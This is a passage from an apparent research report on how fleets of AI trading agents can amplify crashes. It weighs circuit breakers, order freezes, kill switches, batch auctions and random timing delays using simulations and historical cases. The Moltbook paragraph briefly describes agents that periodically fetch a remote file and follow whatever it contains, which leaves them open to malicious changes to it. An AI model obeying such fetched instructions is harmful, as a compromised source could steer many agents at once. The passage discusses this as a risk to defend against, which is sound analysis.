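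Chen also told Vereckey that a 5% threshold was too tight for a market as volatile as China's. A 5% fall is extreme when daily price changes have a standard deviation of 1%, but when the standard deviation is 2.5%, such falls are common enough that the breaker will often stop ordinary trading. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* reports that the halts delayed price adjustment and added to volatility. But Chinese shares had been unstable since the previous summer, and some of the selling would have happened without a breaker.

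The US market-wide breaker tripped four times in ten days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. It had tripped only once before, in 1997. Chen saw no obvious signs that the market was malfunctioning as it neared the limits, and thought it would probably have been fine without the halts. The halts did no obvious lasting damage, and the S&P 500 never fell to the 13% limit. Investors were reacting to serious news over days and weeks, so these halts offer little evidence about feedback loops that last a few minutes.

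### Halting the simulated agents

Wang and Saxena added LULD with a 5% band to their simulated market. LULD paused trading in none of 300 runs with the false headline and 200 or 400 agents, and in none of 1,500 runs with the four real hoaxes.

These crashes did not trigger LULD because the agents are slow by market standards. Their orders arrive over about four minutes, so the five-minute average price that sets the band falls along with the current price. If a share falls steadily from $100 to $92 in four minutes, the average drops to $96.80. The bottom of the band is 5% below that, at $91.96, so the price never reaches it. If the same fall took a few seconds, the average would barely change and the price would reach the bottom of the band at about $95.

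Wang and Saxena also tested three rules that apply to the agents and do not rely on a language model's judgment of the market:

- **Order freeze:** the agents cannot place new orders for ten minutes after the price falls unusually far within 60 seconds. The threshold is three times the standard deviation of price changes over 60 seconds of calm trading.
- **Hard loss limit:** an agent must stop trading once it has lost 3% of the value of a full position. It keeps any shares it still holds, and can never hold more than 300.
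- **Second source:** an agent may act on a headline only if another source confirms it.

The table shows the average deepest fall in price with 400 agents running on DeepSeek's model. The sell program and the outside crash are the two waves of outside selling described earlier, and neither includes a headline.

| Rule | False headline | Sell program | Outside crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
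| Agents, no rule | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| LULD | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Order freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Hard loss limit | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Second source | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| All three agent rules | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The order freeze was the only single rule that worked well against all three shocks. It responds to the first sharp fall, before most of the agents' orders arrive, and does not have to wait four minutes for a model to respond. The loss limit works well when prices fall first, because agents start losing money before they sell. But after a headline, many agents sell before they have lost anything, and 6% of runs still crashed under this rule.

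The loss limit stops an agent from trading but does not sell its shares, and this matters a great deal. When Wang and Saxena replaced it with a stop-loss that sold at the same 3% loss, 400 of 450 shocks ended with the price falling by more than half. The first sales pushed other agents past their limits, and their sales pushed still more agents past theirs. If all 400 agents had bought at the same price, they would reach the limit together and sell everything at once. The order freeze did not help, because stop-loss orders bypassed it. With both rules in place, the outside crash turned into a collapse in all 150 runs.

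Requiring a second source prevents the headline crash completely, but only if the check works for every agent. When it failed for a random half of 400 agents, for instance because a second outlet had copied the first, the market crashed in 88% of runs. With the order freeze and loss limit also in place, the market never crashed. Checking whether a source looks reputable would not be enough, because the real hoaxes came from a hacked news agency account, verified social media accounts and a press release service.

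### The cost of false alarms

The freeze sometimes stops trading when nothing is wrong. In a calm hour, it stopped 400 agents on DeepSeek's model an average of 0.6 times, and 400 on Google's model an average of 2.4 times. Each freeze lasts ten minutes, so the agents on Google's model were frozen for up to 24 minutes of the hour on average.

The threshold is low for a market with so many agents. Based on the simulation's settings, it is probably between 15 and 25 cents, and one agent's sale lowers the price by 12 cents in a calm market, so two agents that happen to sell in the same minute can trigger the freeze. Raising the threshold from three standard deviations to five reduced the false alarms to 0.2 and 1.5 an hour. With the higher threshold, the freeze and the loss limit together still kept every fall within 1.5 percentage points of its size without agents.

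A freeze could also trap clients in a share whose true value has fallen. When the true value fell 8% in the simulation, however, overselling without any rules left clients 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points worse off than if they had kept their shares. With the freeze and loss limit, the price settled within 0.1% of the new true value. But the simulation leaves out clients who need cash urgently or have debts to repay, and ten minutes without being able to sell could be expensive for them.

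The results also depend on who is still trading during a freeze. The simulated value traders keep buying while the agents are frozen, so a freeze removes sellers and leaves the buyers. In May 2010, the prices of individual shares collapsed when the programs supplying offers to buy stopped together. A rule that works well for agents holding small investors' shares could be dangerous for agents acting as market makers.

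### Limiting the agents' combined trades

Kohli's participation breaker responds to how much the agents trade instead of how far the price has moved. Once their combined orders exceed a set share of the market's daily volume, it limits how much they can trade that day. Suppose the market normally trades $100 million a day, the trigger is 20% and the cap is 10%. If the agents together want to sell $25 million, they can sell only $10 million that day.

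Kohli tested three versions in the simulation of agents that manage savings. The table shows how much each version reduced the agents' contribution to the worst five-day market falls and how often each limited trading.

| Trigger and cap, as shares of daily volume | Reduction in worst falls | Days with limits |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 5% | 59% | 54.4% |
| 20% and 10% | 35% | 14.6% |
| 30% and 15% | 27% | 10.2% |

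The strictest version works best, but it trips on more than half of all days, which makes it in effect a permanent limit on trading. None of the three versions measurably changed clients' risk-adjusted performance. When Kohli combined the middle version with measures to desynchronize the agents' trades, the breaker tripped on only 0.7% of days.

Because this breaker measures orders, it can respond to a large wave of selling before prices fall by a set amount. But Kohli's agents follow fixed formulas and cannot rush to trade before the cap applies, as real clients who knew about it might.

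Someone also has to add up the agents' orders across all brokers, since each broker knows only its own clients. Kohli proposes that brokers combine their totals through a system that hides individual trades and adds random noise for privacy. With a million clients or more, the noise made little difference. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, the noise tripped the breaker on many more days, and the breaker reduced the worst falls by 24% instead of 41%. Robinhood's 150,000 agent accounts would be close to the smaller client count.

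### What to measure

A fall in price is easy to measure, but the wrong baseline can make the rule fail, as LULD's moving average did in the simulation. The market-wide breaker avoids this problem because it compares the index with the previous day's close, which stays fixed.

The index can be out of date, though, because it uses each share's most recent trade and some shares start trading late. IEX's *Price discovery during market wide circuit breakers part 1* reports that on 9 March 2020, Chipotle first traded almost a minute and a half after the market opened, and Yum! Brands more than 21 minutes after. The index therefore took several minutes to show how far the market had fallen, and the halt did not begin until 9:34:13.

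Chen argues against relying on price alone, because a large fall may be a reasonable response to bad news. A better rule would respond to signs that trading itself has broken down, such as the nearly empty E-mini order book and the price gaps between markets in May 2010. A regulator could tell from these signs that sellers could no longer reach enough buyers, even without knowing the right price.

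Volatility could also be used to trigger a halt. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* finds that a halt tied to a volatility level has a weaker magnet effect than one tied to a price level, possibly because traders can easily see how far a price is from a fixed limit but find it harder to predict when volatility will cross one.

### Whom to halt, and how to restart

Halting a whole market stops the buyers who might have ended the fall and removes a price that people in related markets may need, as in the sterling crash. Halting only the agents avoids both problems if most of them are selling, but it works only if enough of them are halted. If one broker froze its 200 agents and another let its 200 keep trading, the simulated market would probably still crash, since 200 agents are usually enough to cause a crash.

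Restarting is also risky because, when a ten-minute freeze ends, the agents may still have the same false headline in their prompts and the same shares to sell. If they all prepared orders during the freeze, those orders could arrive within a second instead of over four minutes. A broker could reduce this risk by discarding orders prepared before or during the freeze and making each agent check the news and the price again. Ten minutes may be long enough for a denial to appear, as it was after the 2013 AP hoax.

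Exchanges have also had trouble restarting trading. ICI, which represents the fund industry, argued that the LULD halts of August 2015 worked but that exchanges had no common method for reopening. NYSE Arca held an auction but required the new price to be close to the last one, which could keep a fund from returning quickly to its fair value. The LULD bands also caused a problem because, for larger funds, they narrowed from 10% in the first 15 minutes of trading to 5% afterwards. A price could fall from $100 to $81 in two 10% steps, then need five 5% steps to return to $100, possibly with a pause at each.

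After the sterling crash, firms that had stopped quoting prices resumed between two and 30 minutes later. Some of their programs restarted automatically, while many needed a manager's approval. Waiting for approval protects a firm against restarting a faulty program, but it can keep buyers away after prices have become attractive. The operator of an agent fleet would face the same choice, and one person cannot review hundreds of agents in a few minutes.

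### Kill switches

Regulators have begun to discuss similar controls for AI. In June 2026, Breeden raised the kill switch as a question for research rather than a draft rule. It would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Breeden also asked whether agents' objectives could include public policy goals. The same month, Democrats on the US House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC's chair 13 questions about AI trading agents, including whether they make correlated decisions.

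A switch designed for faulty models might not be used in time, because no agent in the simulated crash malfunctions or breaks a rule. The harm comes from hundreds of them selling within four minutes, so the trigger has to depend on the agents' combined behavior.

Existing rules have a similar gap. US brokers with direct access to exchanges must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. EU firms that trade by algorithm must be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders at once. These controls can stop a program that sends a million orders by mistake, but an ordinary sale of 300 shares would pass a check on any one account.

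Many agents may lack even these basic controls. None of the 15 published designs that Wang and Saxena reviewed describes a way to stop trading without first waiting for a language model. Seven come with code, but none of it enforces a loss or position limit outside the model. QuantAgent's paper, for example, describes a risk agent and a stop-loss, but its released code includes neither. Wang and Saxena also cite a survey in which 72% of US banks had no kill switch for their AI models or no procedure for reporting failures.

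Brokers are in the best position to add an order freeze. Robinhood already keeps each agent in a separate account, so it can tell agents' orders from those that customers place themselves, which an exchange generally cannot do. If regulators wanted a switch that stopped agents across the whole market but let people keep trading, brokers would first have to label the agents' orders.

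## Speed bumps and batch auctions

Speed bumps and batch auctions affect trading all the time, unlike circuit breakers. A speed bump briefly delays orders, while a batch auction collects them over an interval and matches them at a single price. Both are meant to make trading cheaper and fairer, and nearly all the research on them is about trading costs, not crashes.

### The race for stale quotes

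Suppose a market maker is offering shares of an S&P 500 fund at $100.00 when E-mini futures jump in Chicago. The shares are now worth $100.05, so the market maker tries to cancel its stale offer. Other fast firms have seen the same jump and try to buy at $100.00 first, which traders call sniping. An exchange normally processes messages one at a time, so one firm's message is processed first even if all the firms react equally fast. If five firms try to buy and all six are equally fast, the market maker loses the race five times out of six.

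The economists Budish, Cramton and Shim described this problem in 2015. Market makers cover their losses by quoting a wider gap between their buying and selling prices, at other investors' expense. Trading firms also spend heavily to become a few microseconds (millionths of a second) faster.

Ordinary market data show only who won each race. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022) used nine weeks of messages sent to the London Stock Exchange in 2015, including failed attempts to buy or cancel. Each of the 100 largest UK shares had about 537 races a day, roughly one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. An average race was worth about £2, but races accounted for 22% of trading volume. Six firms won 82% of the races.

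Aquilina and colleagues put the cost to any one investor at only 0.53 basis points, or 53 pence on a £10,000 trade. Investors paid just over three basis points in total to trade immediately, so ending the races would cut that cost by about 17%. Across the world's stock markets, the races are worth about $5 billion a year.

### Delays for everyone and delays for some

The US stock exchange IEX delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds. In their research review *Are Speed Bumps Beneficial?*, Aramian and Comerton-Forde (2023) point out that the delay does not affect all orders equally. IEX reprices pegged orders, which follow the best price in the wider market, without delay. When prices move elsewhere, it can update a pegged order before a sniper's order gets through.

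If a delay applied equally to buying and canceling, the same firm would still win each race. The review describes an experiment by Khapko and Zoican in which participants spent 20% less on speed when market makers could cancel without delay. An equal delay did not change their spending.

IEX's opponents argued that its delay would make quotes unreliable. The SEC still approved IEX as an exchange in 2016, treating a delay of less than a millisecond as negligible, according to the Star-Advertiser's *Newest stock exchange looks to slow down high-speed traders*.

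IEX then introduced exchange trading in stages, in alphabetical order of stock symbols. Hu (2018), in *Intentional Access Delays, Market Quality, and Price Discovery*, used this rollout to show that trading costs fell on average. Alphabetical order makes the comparison a good one because a stock's symbol has little to do with how easily it trades. But IEX had used the delay since 2013, before it became an exchange, so Hu could not separate the effect of the delay from that of exchange status. In a dissertation, Zhu (2022) found that more volatile stocks benefited more, and that a very similar speed bump on the NYSE American exchange had a very different effect because of a few differences in design.

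TSX Alpha, a Canadian exchange, introduced a more selective delay in September 2015. It held most orders for a random one to three milliseconds, but traders who paid a higher fee could post and cancel large standing offers without delay. In *The Value of a Millisecond* (2017), Chen, Foley and colleagues studied how high-speed trading firms used this exemption.

A pension fund that wants to sell 2,000 shares might send orders for 500 to each of four exchanges. Three orders execute immediately, while the fourth waits at Alpha. Buyers on Alpha see the other trades, suspect that someone is selling a large number of shares, and cancel their orders. The fund sells only 1,500 shares and has to find another buyer for the rest, probably at a lower price. A small investor who needs only one exchange does not have this problem.

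Researchers disagree about the effect on the whole market. Chen, Foley and colleagues concluded that total trading costs rose, while the Bank of Canada's *Speed Segmentation on Exchanges* (2018) found no evidence of a change. Alpha introduced new fees on the same day as the delay, so the delay's effect is hard to isolate. Aramian and Comerton-Forde reviewed these and other studies and concluded that speed bumps improve trading on the exchange that uses them, but that the evidence for the whole market is inconclusive.

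In July 2023, Alpha replaced the random delay with a fixed one of one millisecond. The pension fund can now send its other three orders a millisecond after its Alpha order, so that all four arrive together. According to TSX (2023), institutions that tried to trade against offers on Alpha got 87% of the shares they sought after the change, up from 75%. TSX has an interest in presenting the change as a success, but one would expect this improvement when large investors can time their orders.

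### Trading in batches

As a more thorough remedy, Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed holding an auction at short, regular intervals, for example every tenth of a second. All orders that arrive within an interval count as simultaneous, so being a microsecond faster is worth almost nothing. A market maker with a stale offer usually has time to cancel it before the auction. If it doesn't, the snipers have to outbid one another, which pushes the price from $100.00 towards $100.05.

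Until 23 March 2020, when it switched to continuous trading, Taiwan's stock exchange held an auction about every five seconds. It was the only large exchange still trading mainly in batches. *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) compares the exchange's 100 largest companies with Korean shares over the same months. After the switch, market makers lost more to better-informed or faster traders, as the theory predicts, and trading costs rose overall. In less heavily traded shares, other savings canceled out the increase. Measures of price accuracy gave mixed results.

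Citadel Securities' *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) presents the same switch as a clear success. It reports that the number of shares on offer near the current price more than doubled and that volatility fell by 18% relative to Hong Kong. Citadel Securities is a market maker, so it has a stake in the question. The 18% is the sum of a 5.5% fall in Taiwan and a 12.5% rise in Hong Kong, but the ratio of the two changes gives a relative fall of about 16%. Neither study can fully isolate the effect of batching, because the pandemic was disrupting markets at the time and Taiwan introduced new types of order on the same day.

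Earlier changes in Taiwan suggest that the exact interval between auctions matters little for ordinary volatility. The exchange shortened it in steps from 25 seconds to five between 2010 and 2014. In *Call Auction Frequency and Market Quality*, Twu and Wang (2017) found that the market was most stable at ten seconds, but few of the changes had a statistically significant effect on stability. In a study by Zhang and Ibikunle, cited in *Clearing time randomization and transaction fees for auction market design* (2024), auctions held more than once a second protected market makers but widened the gap between buying and selling prices.

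Today batch auctions mostly supplement continuous trading. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that Cboe Europe and Deutsche Börse's Xetra run periodic auctions alongside continuous trading. Many exchanges also open and close the day with an auction. But *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) notes that major exchanges have not replaced continuous trading with frequent auctions. One reason, according to research cited in *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026), is that exchanges make money by selling faster access. Another is that exchanges earn fees on trading volume, which rose in Taiwan after the switch.

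### What delays do to a feedback loop

Delaying every order equally leaves the orders as bunched as before. If 400 agents' sales would have arrived over four minutes, they will still take four minutes to arrive. IEX's delay is also far too short to matter to such agents, since a 240-second decision takes nearly 700,000 times as long.

A selective delay could affect a crash indirectly, by changing how many buyers are in the market. Market makers who worry less about snipers may keep quoting when prices are volatile. But on an exchange like Alpha, buyers can see a wave of selling reach other exchanges and cancel their orders before it reaches them. The selling then moves the price further, which raises the feedback gain. Chen, Foley and colleagues warn that Alpha's speed bump made the order book less resilient, though they did not study a crash.

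### What batching does to a crash

The most direct evidence on batch auctions and crashes comes from one Indian stock. In *On Frequent Batch Auctions for Stocks*, Jagannathan (2019) matched the stock's actual orders from April to June 2006 in simulated auctions. On two days in May, the price had fallen by more than 3% and recovered within 15 minutes. Auctions every second produced almost the same prices and trades as continuous trading, but auctions every minute made the crashes significantly milder.

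The replay assumes that traders would have sent the same orders under either system. But people who sold because the price was falling might have sold less if it had fallen less, so the replay could understate the benefit of auctions. It could also overstate the benefit, because one-minute auctions left short-term traders holding far more stock at the end of the day, and those traders might have responded by trading less or leaving the market.

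A small example shows how an auction can help. A share last traded at $100, and the order book holds offers to buy 600 shares at each of $99, $98, $97 and $96, and 1,000 shares at $95. Ten agents then each sell 300 shares at whatever price they can get. In the last column, additional buyers who want 2,000 shares at up to $98 arrive before the auction.

| | Continuous trading | Auction, same buyers | Auction, more buyers |
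|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest price | $95 | $95 | $98 |
| Average price the agents get | $97 | $95 | $98 |

If the auction attracts no more buyers than continuous trading would, the price falls just as far, and the agents' clients do worse because every share sells at the lowest price. The benefit comes from extra buyers, who in continuous trading might arrive a few seconds too late, after other agents had seen a price of $95 and decided to sell.

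Auctions also work well when buy and sell orders cancel out, but few orders cancel when the agents are correlated. In the theory section's example of 400 agents, sellers outnumber buyers by 20 when the agents are uncorrelated and by about 260 when their correlation is 0.41. In the correlated case, the auction would have to find outside buyers for about 260 agents' shares.

### How long an auction interval would need to be

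The simulated headline crash, with 112,000 shares sold over four minutes, gives a rough idea of how long the interval between auctions would need to be. The table shows the discount at which an auction would balance if value traders brought all the demand they had built up since the last one.

| Auctions | Shares agents sell in one auction | Shares value traders buy per dollar of discount | Discount |
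|---|---|---|---|
| Every second | 467 | 80 | $5.83 |
| Every minute | 28,000 | 4,800 | $5.83 |
| Every ten minutes, with all sales in one auction | 112,000 | 48,000 | $2.33 |
| Every minute, with all sales in one auction | 112,000 | 4,800 | $23.33 |

Lengthening the auction interval from one second to one minute doesn't help here, because supply and demand in each auction both grow 60-fold. An auction reduces the price fall only if its interval is longer than the selling lasts. One-minute auctions could have helped in India if the selling came in bursts of less than a minute, but they would do little against agents whose sales are spread over four minutes.

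The last row shows how batching could make a crash worse, because an auction result is itself a shared signal. If all 400 agents started a new decision whenever a result appeared, they would finish at about the same time and send their orders to the same auction. Only one minute's worth of buyers would be there for all their sales.

These figures are only arithmetic and ignore that buyers withdraw in a crash, but they show that the two purposes of batching conflict. An interval of a tenth of a second is enough to stop sniping, and Twu and Wang suggest about two seconds for Taiwan. Damping a slow fleet's sales could take an interval of several minutes, during which nobody could trade and prices would go out of date.

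### How often the agents decide

Changing how often agents decide has a much larger effect than any speed bump now in use. Wang and Saxena repeated their two waves of outside selling with 400 agents on DeepSeek's model and shortened the time between decisions. The table gives the average deepest fall in price.

| Time between decisions | Sell program | Outside crash |
|---|---|---|
| No agents | 2.6% | 9.2% |
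| 240 seconds | 6.6% | 17.3% |
| 120 seconds | 13.6% | 24.6% |
| 60 seconds | 24.2% | 35.9% |

The agents hold 120,000 shares in every case, but faster agents notice the fall sooner and sell within a shorter time. If all of them sold during one cycle, they would sell 500 shares a second on a 240-second cycle and 2,000 a second on a 60-second cycle. The outside seller adds about 733 a second. Value traders would match the combined sales at a discount of about $15 in the first case and $34 in the second, close to the simulated falls of 17.3% and 35.9%.

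Faster models could therefore make a fleet more dangerous even if its instructions and holdings stay the same. An owner has little reason to slow an agent down, because an agent that sells ahead of the others gets a better price. A broker or regulator would probably have to set any speed limit.

Slower decisions should help for the same reason. With a 16-minute cycle, 400 agents would sell at the same average rate as 100 agents on a four-minute cycle, and 100 agents crashed the market in only 2% of headline runs. Wang and Saxena did not test a cycle that long for the whole fleet, but they tested agents that split each sale into equal orders spread over one cycle. With 200 agents, splitting each sale in two reduced headline crashes from about 90% of runs to about 15%, and splitting it in four prevented them. With 400 or more agents, the market still crashed in every run.

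As in the theory section, the delay has to come before an agent reads the price. If a broker only limited each agent to one order every 16 minutes, an agent that watched the market constantly and had not traded recently could still sell immediately. Even a limit on reading the price spreads out the sales only if the agents read it at different times.

The length of the cycle matters much less with the order freeze and hard loss limit from the previous section. With both in place, the outside crash was still 9.2% when agents decided every 60 seconds, the same as with no agents.

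## Randomized timing and staggered schedules

Agents that decide less often do less damage in a crash, but it also matters whether they decide at the same time. If 400 agents each check a price every four minutes, their orders arrive steadily when the checks are spread out and in a burst when they coincide. Network engineers addressed the same problem decades ago by adding a random delay, called jitter, to each machine's schedule.

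### Routers that fall into step

Machines that start at different times can gradually synchronize on their own. In 1988, the routers at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory each sent the others an update every 120 seconds. Within hours of a restart after a failure, they were all sending at the same time. *The Synchronization of Periodic Routing Messages* (Floyd and Jacobson, 1994) explains how this can happen.

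In their model, a router restarts its timer only after it has sent its own update and processed any that arrived in the meantime. Each update takes 0.11 seconds. If two timers run out within that time, each router handles the other's update before restarting its timer, so the two restart together and send their next updates at the same time. A group of ten needs 1.1 seconds to process its updates, while a router on its own needs 0.11. The group therefore falls about a second further behind the other routers each round, and any router whose timer runs out during that second joins the group.

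Random variation can break up a group, but a router leaves only if it happens to finish its wait a full processing time ahead of the rest. If the random part is at most 0.05 seconds either way, the timers in a group never differ by more than 0.1 seconds, which is too little for any router to leave. Floyd and Jacobson found that a random part of about ten times the processing time breaks groups up quickly. Their simpler rule is to choose each wait at random between half and one and a half times its normal length, or between one and three minutes for a two-minute timer.

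Adding a single router can abruptly change the network from scattered to synchronized. With 0.11 seconds of random jitter, the model synchronizes at about nine routers. With 0.3 seconds, it takes about 22. More jitter raised the number of routers the network could hold before synchronizing but didn't remove the limit, so a test on a small network could miss the problem.

Jitter later became routine in internet routing. Under the *Jitter* section of RFC 1771, an older standard, routers multiply certain timers by a random factor between 0.75 and 1, so a 30-second timer runs for 22.5 to 30 seconds.

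### Retrying after an outage

Most programs synchronize because they react to the same event or the same clock, not because they affect one another's timers. Floyd and Jacobson mention users who all fetched the latest weather map every hour on the hour. They also describe a file server whose clients all began recovery at once when it came back from a failure, which delayed the recovery.

Suppose 6,000 agents are waiting for an online service that can accept 100 connections a second. If they all reconnect when its status page turns green, most fail. If each then waits exactly a minute, nearly all return together and most fail again. If each instead waits a random time of up to a minute, about 100 arrive each second, which the service can handle.

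An agent usually doesn't know how many others are waiting, so it cannot choose the right window in advance. The standard solution is to double the window after every failure. An agent that starts with a random wait of up to one second reaches a window of 64 seconds on its seventh attempt. Doubling a fixed wait would not help, because agents that failed together would also retry together.

Jitter spreads requests out but does not reduce their number. If agents keep requesting 150 connections a second, this service will need more capacity or will have to reject some of the requests.

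### The delay in electric-car chargers

British law requires home and workplace car chargers to use jitter, a random delay in when they start charging. Many owners set their cars to charge when cheaper night-time electricity begins, which makes that time a shared signal. If 100,000 cars each begin drawing 7 kilowatts at midnight, demand jumps by 700 megawatts, about the output of a large power station.

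*The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* require a charger, by default, to wait for a random time of up to ten minutes before it starts charging or changes its rate. In the example, demand then rises by about 70 megawatts a minute, which gives power stations time to respond. The charger must also be able to wait for up to 30 minutes, and the maximum must be remotely adjustable. The rule took effect on 30 June 2022, according to the official guidance (2022).

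Owners can cancel the random delay, but few have a reason to, because a car that is plugged in all night loses nothing by starting at 12:07 instead of midnight. Total demand is unchanged, since all 100,000 cars are charging by 12:10. The delay helps because sudden changes in load are harder for the grid to handle than the load itself.

Chargers that are helping to balance the grid at that moment are exempt from the random delay. If a power station fails, the grid operator wants thousands of chargers to cut their demand at once, and random delays would interfere with that. Markets have a similar problem, because a random delay on every order would hold back the value traders who stop a fall as well as the agents causing it.

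### AI agents on timers

Some AI agents run on timers, and at least one developer staggers their start times. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can repeat a task on a schedule, such as checking every hour whether a piece of software has passed its tests. According to Anthropic's documentation, if every task ran exactly on time, many would call the company's servers at the same moment. Claude Code therefore delays most recurring tasks by up to half the time between runs, with a maximum of 30 minutes.

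In March 2026, the maximum delay was 10% of the gap between runs, capped at 15 minutes, according to the-gigi's *Claude Code Deep Dive* (2026). For an hourly task, the maximum has since grown from six minutes to 30. If 6,000 users scheduled a task for the start of every hour, the servers would have received about 1,000 calls a minute for six minutes under the old limit, and would receive about 200 a minute for 30 minutes under the new one.

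A task that runs at even intervals is late by the same amount every time. Anthropic explains that scheduled tasks in the desktop version also get a fixed delay of a few minutes. A fixed delay is enough when timers don't affect one another, because tasks that start out spread apart stay that way. But Floyd and Jacobson point out that machines that start together also stay together if their timers have no random part. The delays therefore have to differ from the beginning.

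Two features of Claude Code work against the staggering. Tasks that run every five minutes get no delay, because a delay would push each run past the expiry of a five-minute cache of earlier work. Many sessions on this schedule may therefore still call at about the same time. Users can also let the agent choose its own interval, between a minute and an hour, and it waits less when there is more activity. If thousands of agents were watching the same failing service, they could all decide to check it more often when it was least able to handle the traffic. However, an agent that misses several runs makes up only one of them, so an outage does not leave a large backlog.

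Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that became popular in early 2026, is the clearest case of many agents polling one file. Many of its agents ran on OpenClaw, a program that wakes an agent at regular intervals to check whether anything needs attention. The default interval is 30 minutes, or an hour in some setups, according to *Agents of Chaos* (2026). Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, noticed that Moltbook's installation instructions had agents fetch a file from its website every four hours or more and follow whatever it contained. He pointed out how much this relied on the site's owner being honest and the site staying secure.

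The timers offered some accidental protection. An agent that wakes every half hour and fetches the file if at least four hours have passed since its last fetch will fetch it every four to four and a half hours. If the agents started at different times, a malicious change to the file would take up to four and a half hours to reach them all. If someone noticed the change and removed it after 45 minutes, about five sixths of the agents would not have fetched it.

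An agent on a slow timer can still react quickly. *Fast Response or Silence* (2026) examined 223,316 messages on Moltbook and found that about 10% received a reply within an hour. Half of the replies came within five seconds and 90% within 50 seconds. Agents that woke only every 30 minutes would have taken about 15 minutes on average to reply, so most of the replies must have come from agents that were already active. Even if timers spread out when agents fetched instructions, they would not have spread out these replies.

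Developers are also replacing polling with direct notification. Claude Code, for example, can receive a message as soon as a software test fails. If a broker sent headlines to trading agents this way, all of them would read a false report in the same second. Only differences in their decision times would stagger their orders.

### Random delays on trading venues

Some currency platforms use random delays to make speed less valuable. ParFX, which opened in 2013, holds each order for a random 20 to 80 milliseconds. EBS, the platform where Chaboud and colleagues studied trading programs, collects messages for a few milliseconds and then shuffles them. TSX Alpha's former delay, described in the previous section, was also random.

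On a venue without delays, a firm that is one millisecond faster than its rival always wins. If the venue delays each order by a random time within a 60-millisecond window, the faster firm wins only about 52% of the time. An advantage of five millionths of a second, typical of the London races, is then practically worthless.

A firm can get around this by sending copies of its order. If a venue draws a separate delay for each message, the firm needs only one copy to get a short one. Suppose it sends k copies, each with a random delay between zero and W. The k delays divide the window into k + 1 gaps, which are equally long on average, so:

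average delay of the first copy = W / (k + 1)

With a 60-millisecond window, one order waits 30 milliseconds on average, and the first of nine copies to be released waits six. Against a rival that sends a single order at the same time, the firm with nine copies wins 90% of the time. Its remaining copies arrive after the offer has gone. If the rival also sends nine, the odds are even again, but the venue has to process 18 messages instead of two.

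A venue can discourage traders from sending copies of an order to get a shorter random delay by charging for each message or by applying the same delay to all of a trader's messages. The second method works only if traders cannot open extra accounts. Otherwise, they will compete by opening more accounts instead of by being faster.

An investor could use the same trick with slow agents. An agent that reads the news every 240 seconds sees a headline after two minutes on average. With four agents on independent random schedules, the first sees it after an average of 240/5, or 48, seconds. If the four are evenly spaced, the average is 30 seconds. The investor could let whichever agent reads the headline first sell the whole position. A simple program that constantly watched the news and started the agent when a headline appeared would be faster.

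Stock exchanges also use chance to end auctions. The London Stock Exchange, for instance, closes its end-of-day auction at a random moment within a 30-second window. Traders who wait until the last instant to place or cancel a large order, so that nobody else can react, therefore risk missing the close. Copies do not help, because a single draw sets the closing time for everyone. But a random ending does not spread sales out, because every order in the auction still trades at the same time.

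### Why traders would skip the delay

Sellers in a falling market lose money by waiting, unlike car owners, who lose almost nothing. In the previous section's example, ten agents sell 300 shares each to buyers whose offers run from $99 down to $95. The first agent gets $99 a share and the last gets $95, a difference of $1,200 on 300 shares. An agent with a random place in the queue gets $97 a share on average, so one that skips its delay and sells first gains $600.

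If all the agents staggered their sales over a long enough period, more buyers would arrive and most of the agents would get a better price. But each agent would do better still by selling before the others, so a broker that imposed staggering might lose customers to one that didn't, unless a rule required every broker to impose it.

How delays are assigned also matters more for trading than for routine polling. If each agent kept the same delay, as most Claude Code tasks do, some clients would always sell early and others always late. Drawing a new delay for each sale would at least spread the disadvantage among clients.

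### Staggering a simulated fleet

The agents in Wang and Saxena's simulation start their 240-second cycles at different moments. In a further test, Wang and Saxena also gave each agent its own cycle length, drawn at random between 60 and 600 seconds. The share of runs that crashed fell from 100% to 13% with 400 agents running on DeepSeek's model, but 97% still crashed with 600 agents.

The selling rate explains most of this. On the common cycle, 400 agents sell 467 shares a second after the false headline. With individual cycles, an agent that takes one minute to decide places its order between one and two minutes after the headline, while one that takes ten minutes places it between ten and 20 minutes after. The combined rate never rises above about 144 shares a second. (This is a calculation from the simulation's settings, not a result that Wang and Saxena report. It assumes that each order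 arrives one full cycle after the agent reads the headline, as in their main simulation.)

The table applies the same calculation to other fleets and sets the results beside the crash rates from the simulation.

| Agents | Cycle | Highest selling rate, shares a second | Headline runs that crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 240 seconds | 117 | 2% |
| 400 | 60 to 600 seconds | 144 | 13% |
| 150 | 240 seconds | 175 | 30% |
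| 600 | 60 to 600 seconds | 216 | 97% |
| 200 | 240 seconds | 233 | 92% |
| 400 | 240 seconds | 467 | 100% |

The 400 agents with individual cycles fall between fleets of 100 and 150 on the common cycle in how fast they sell and how often they crash the market. The 600 agents crash it slightly more often than their selling rate would suggest, probably because they keep selling at that rate for eight minutes instead of four. As with the routers, more variation in timing allows a larger fleet, but a large enough fleet is still unsafe.

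Some of the benefit comes from slower decisions, because the individual cycles average 330 seconds. If all 400 agents had a cycle of exactly 330 seconds, they would sell about 339 shares a second, so slower decisions account for the drop from 467 to 339 and variation accounts for the rest. But the variation requires some owners to accept a ten-minute cycle while others sell within two minutes.

Individual cycles helped less when prices fell without a headline. With 400 agents on DeepSeek's model, they reduced the outside crash from 17.3% to 13.3% and the fall caused by the milder sell program from 6.6% to 5.4%. A fall that lasts several minutes gives agents with short cycles several chances to notice it and sell.

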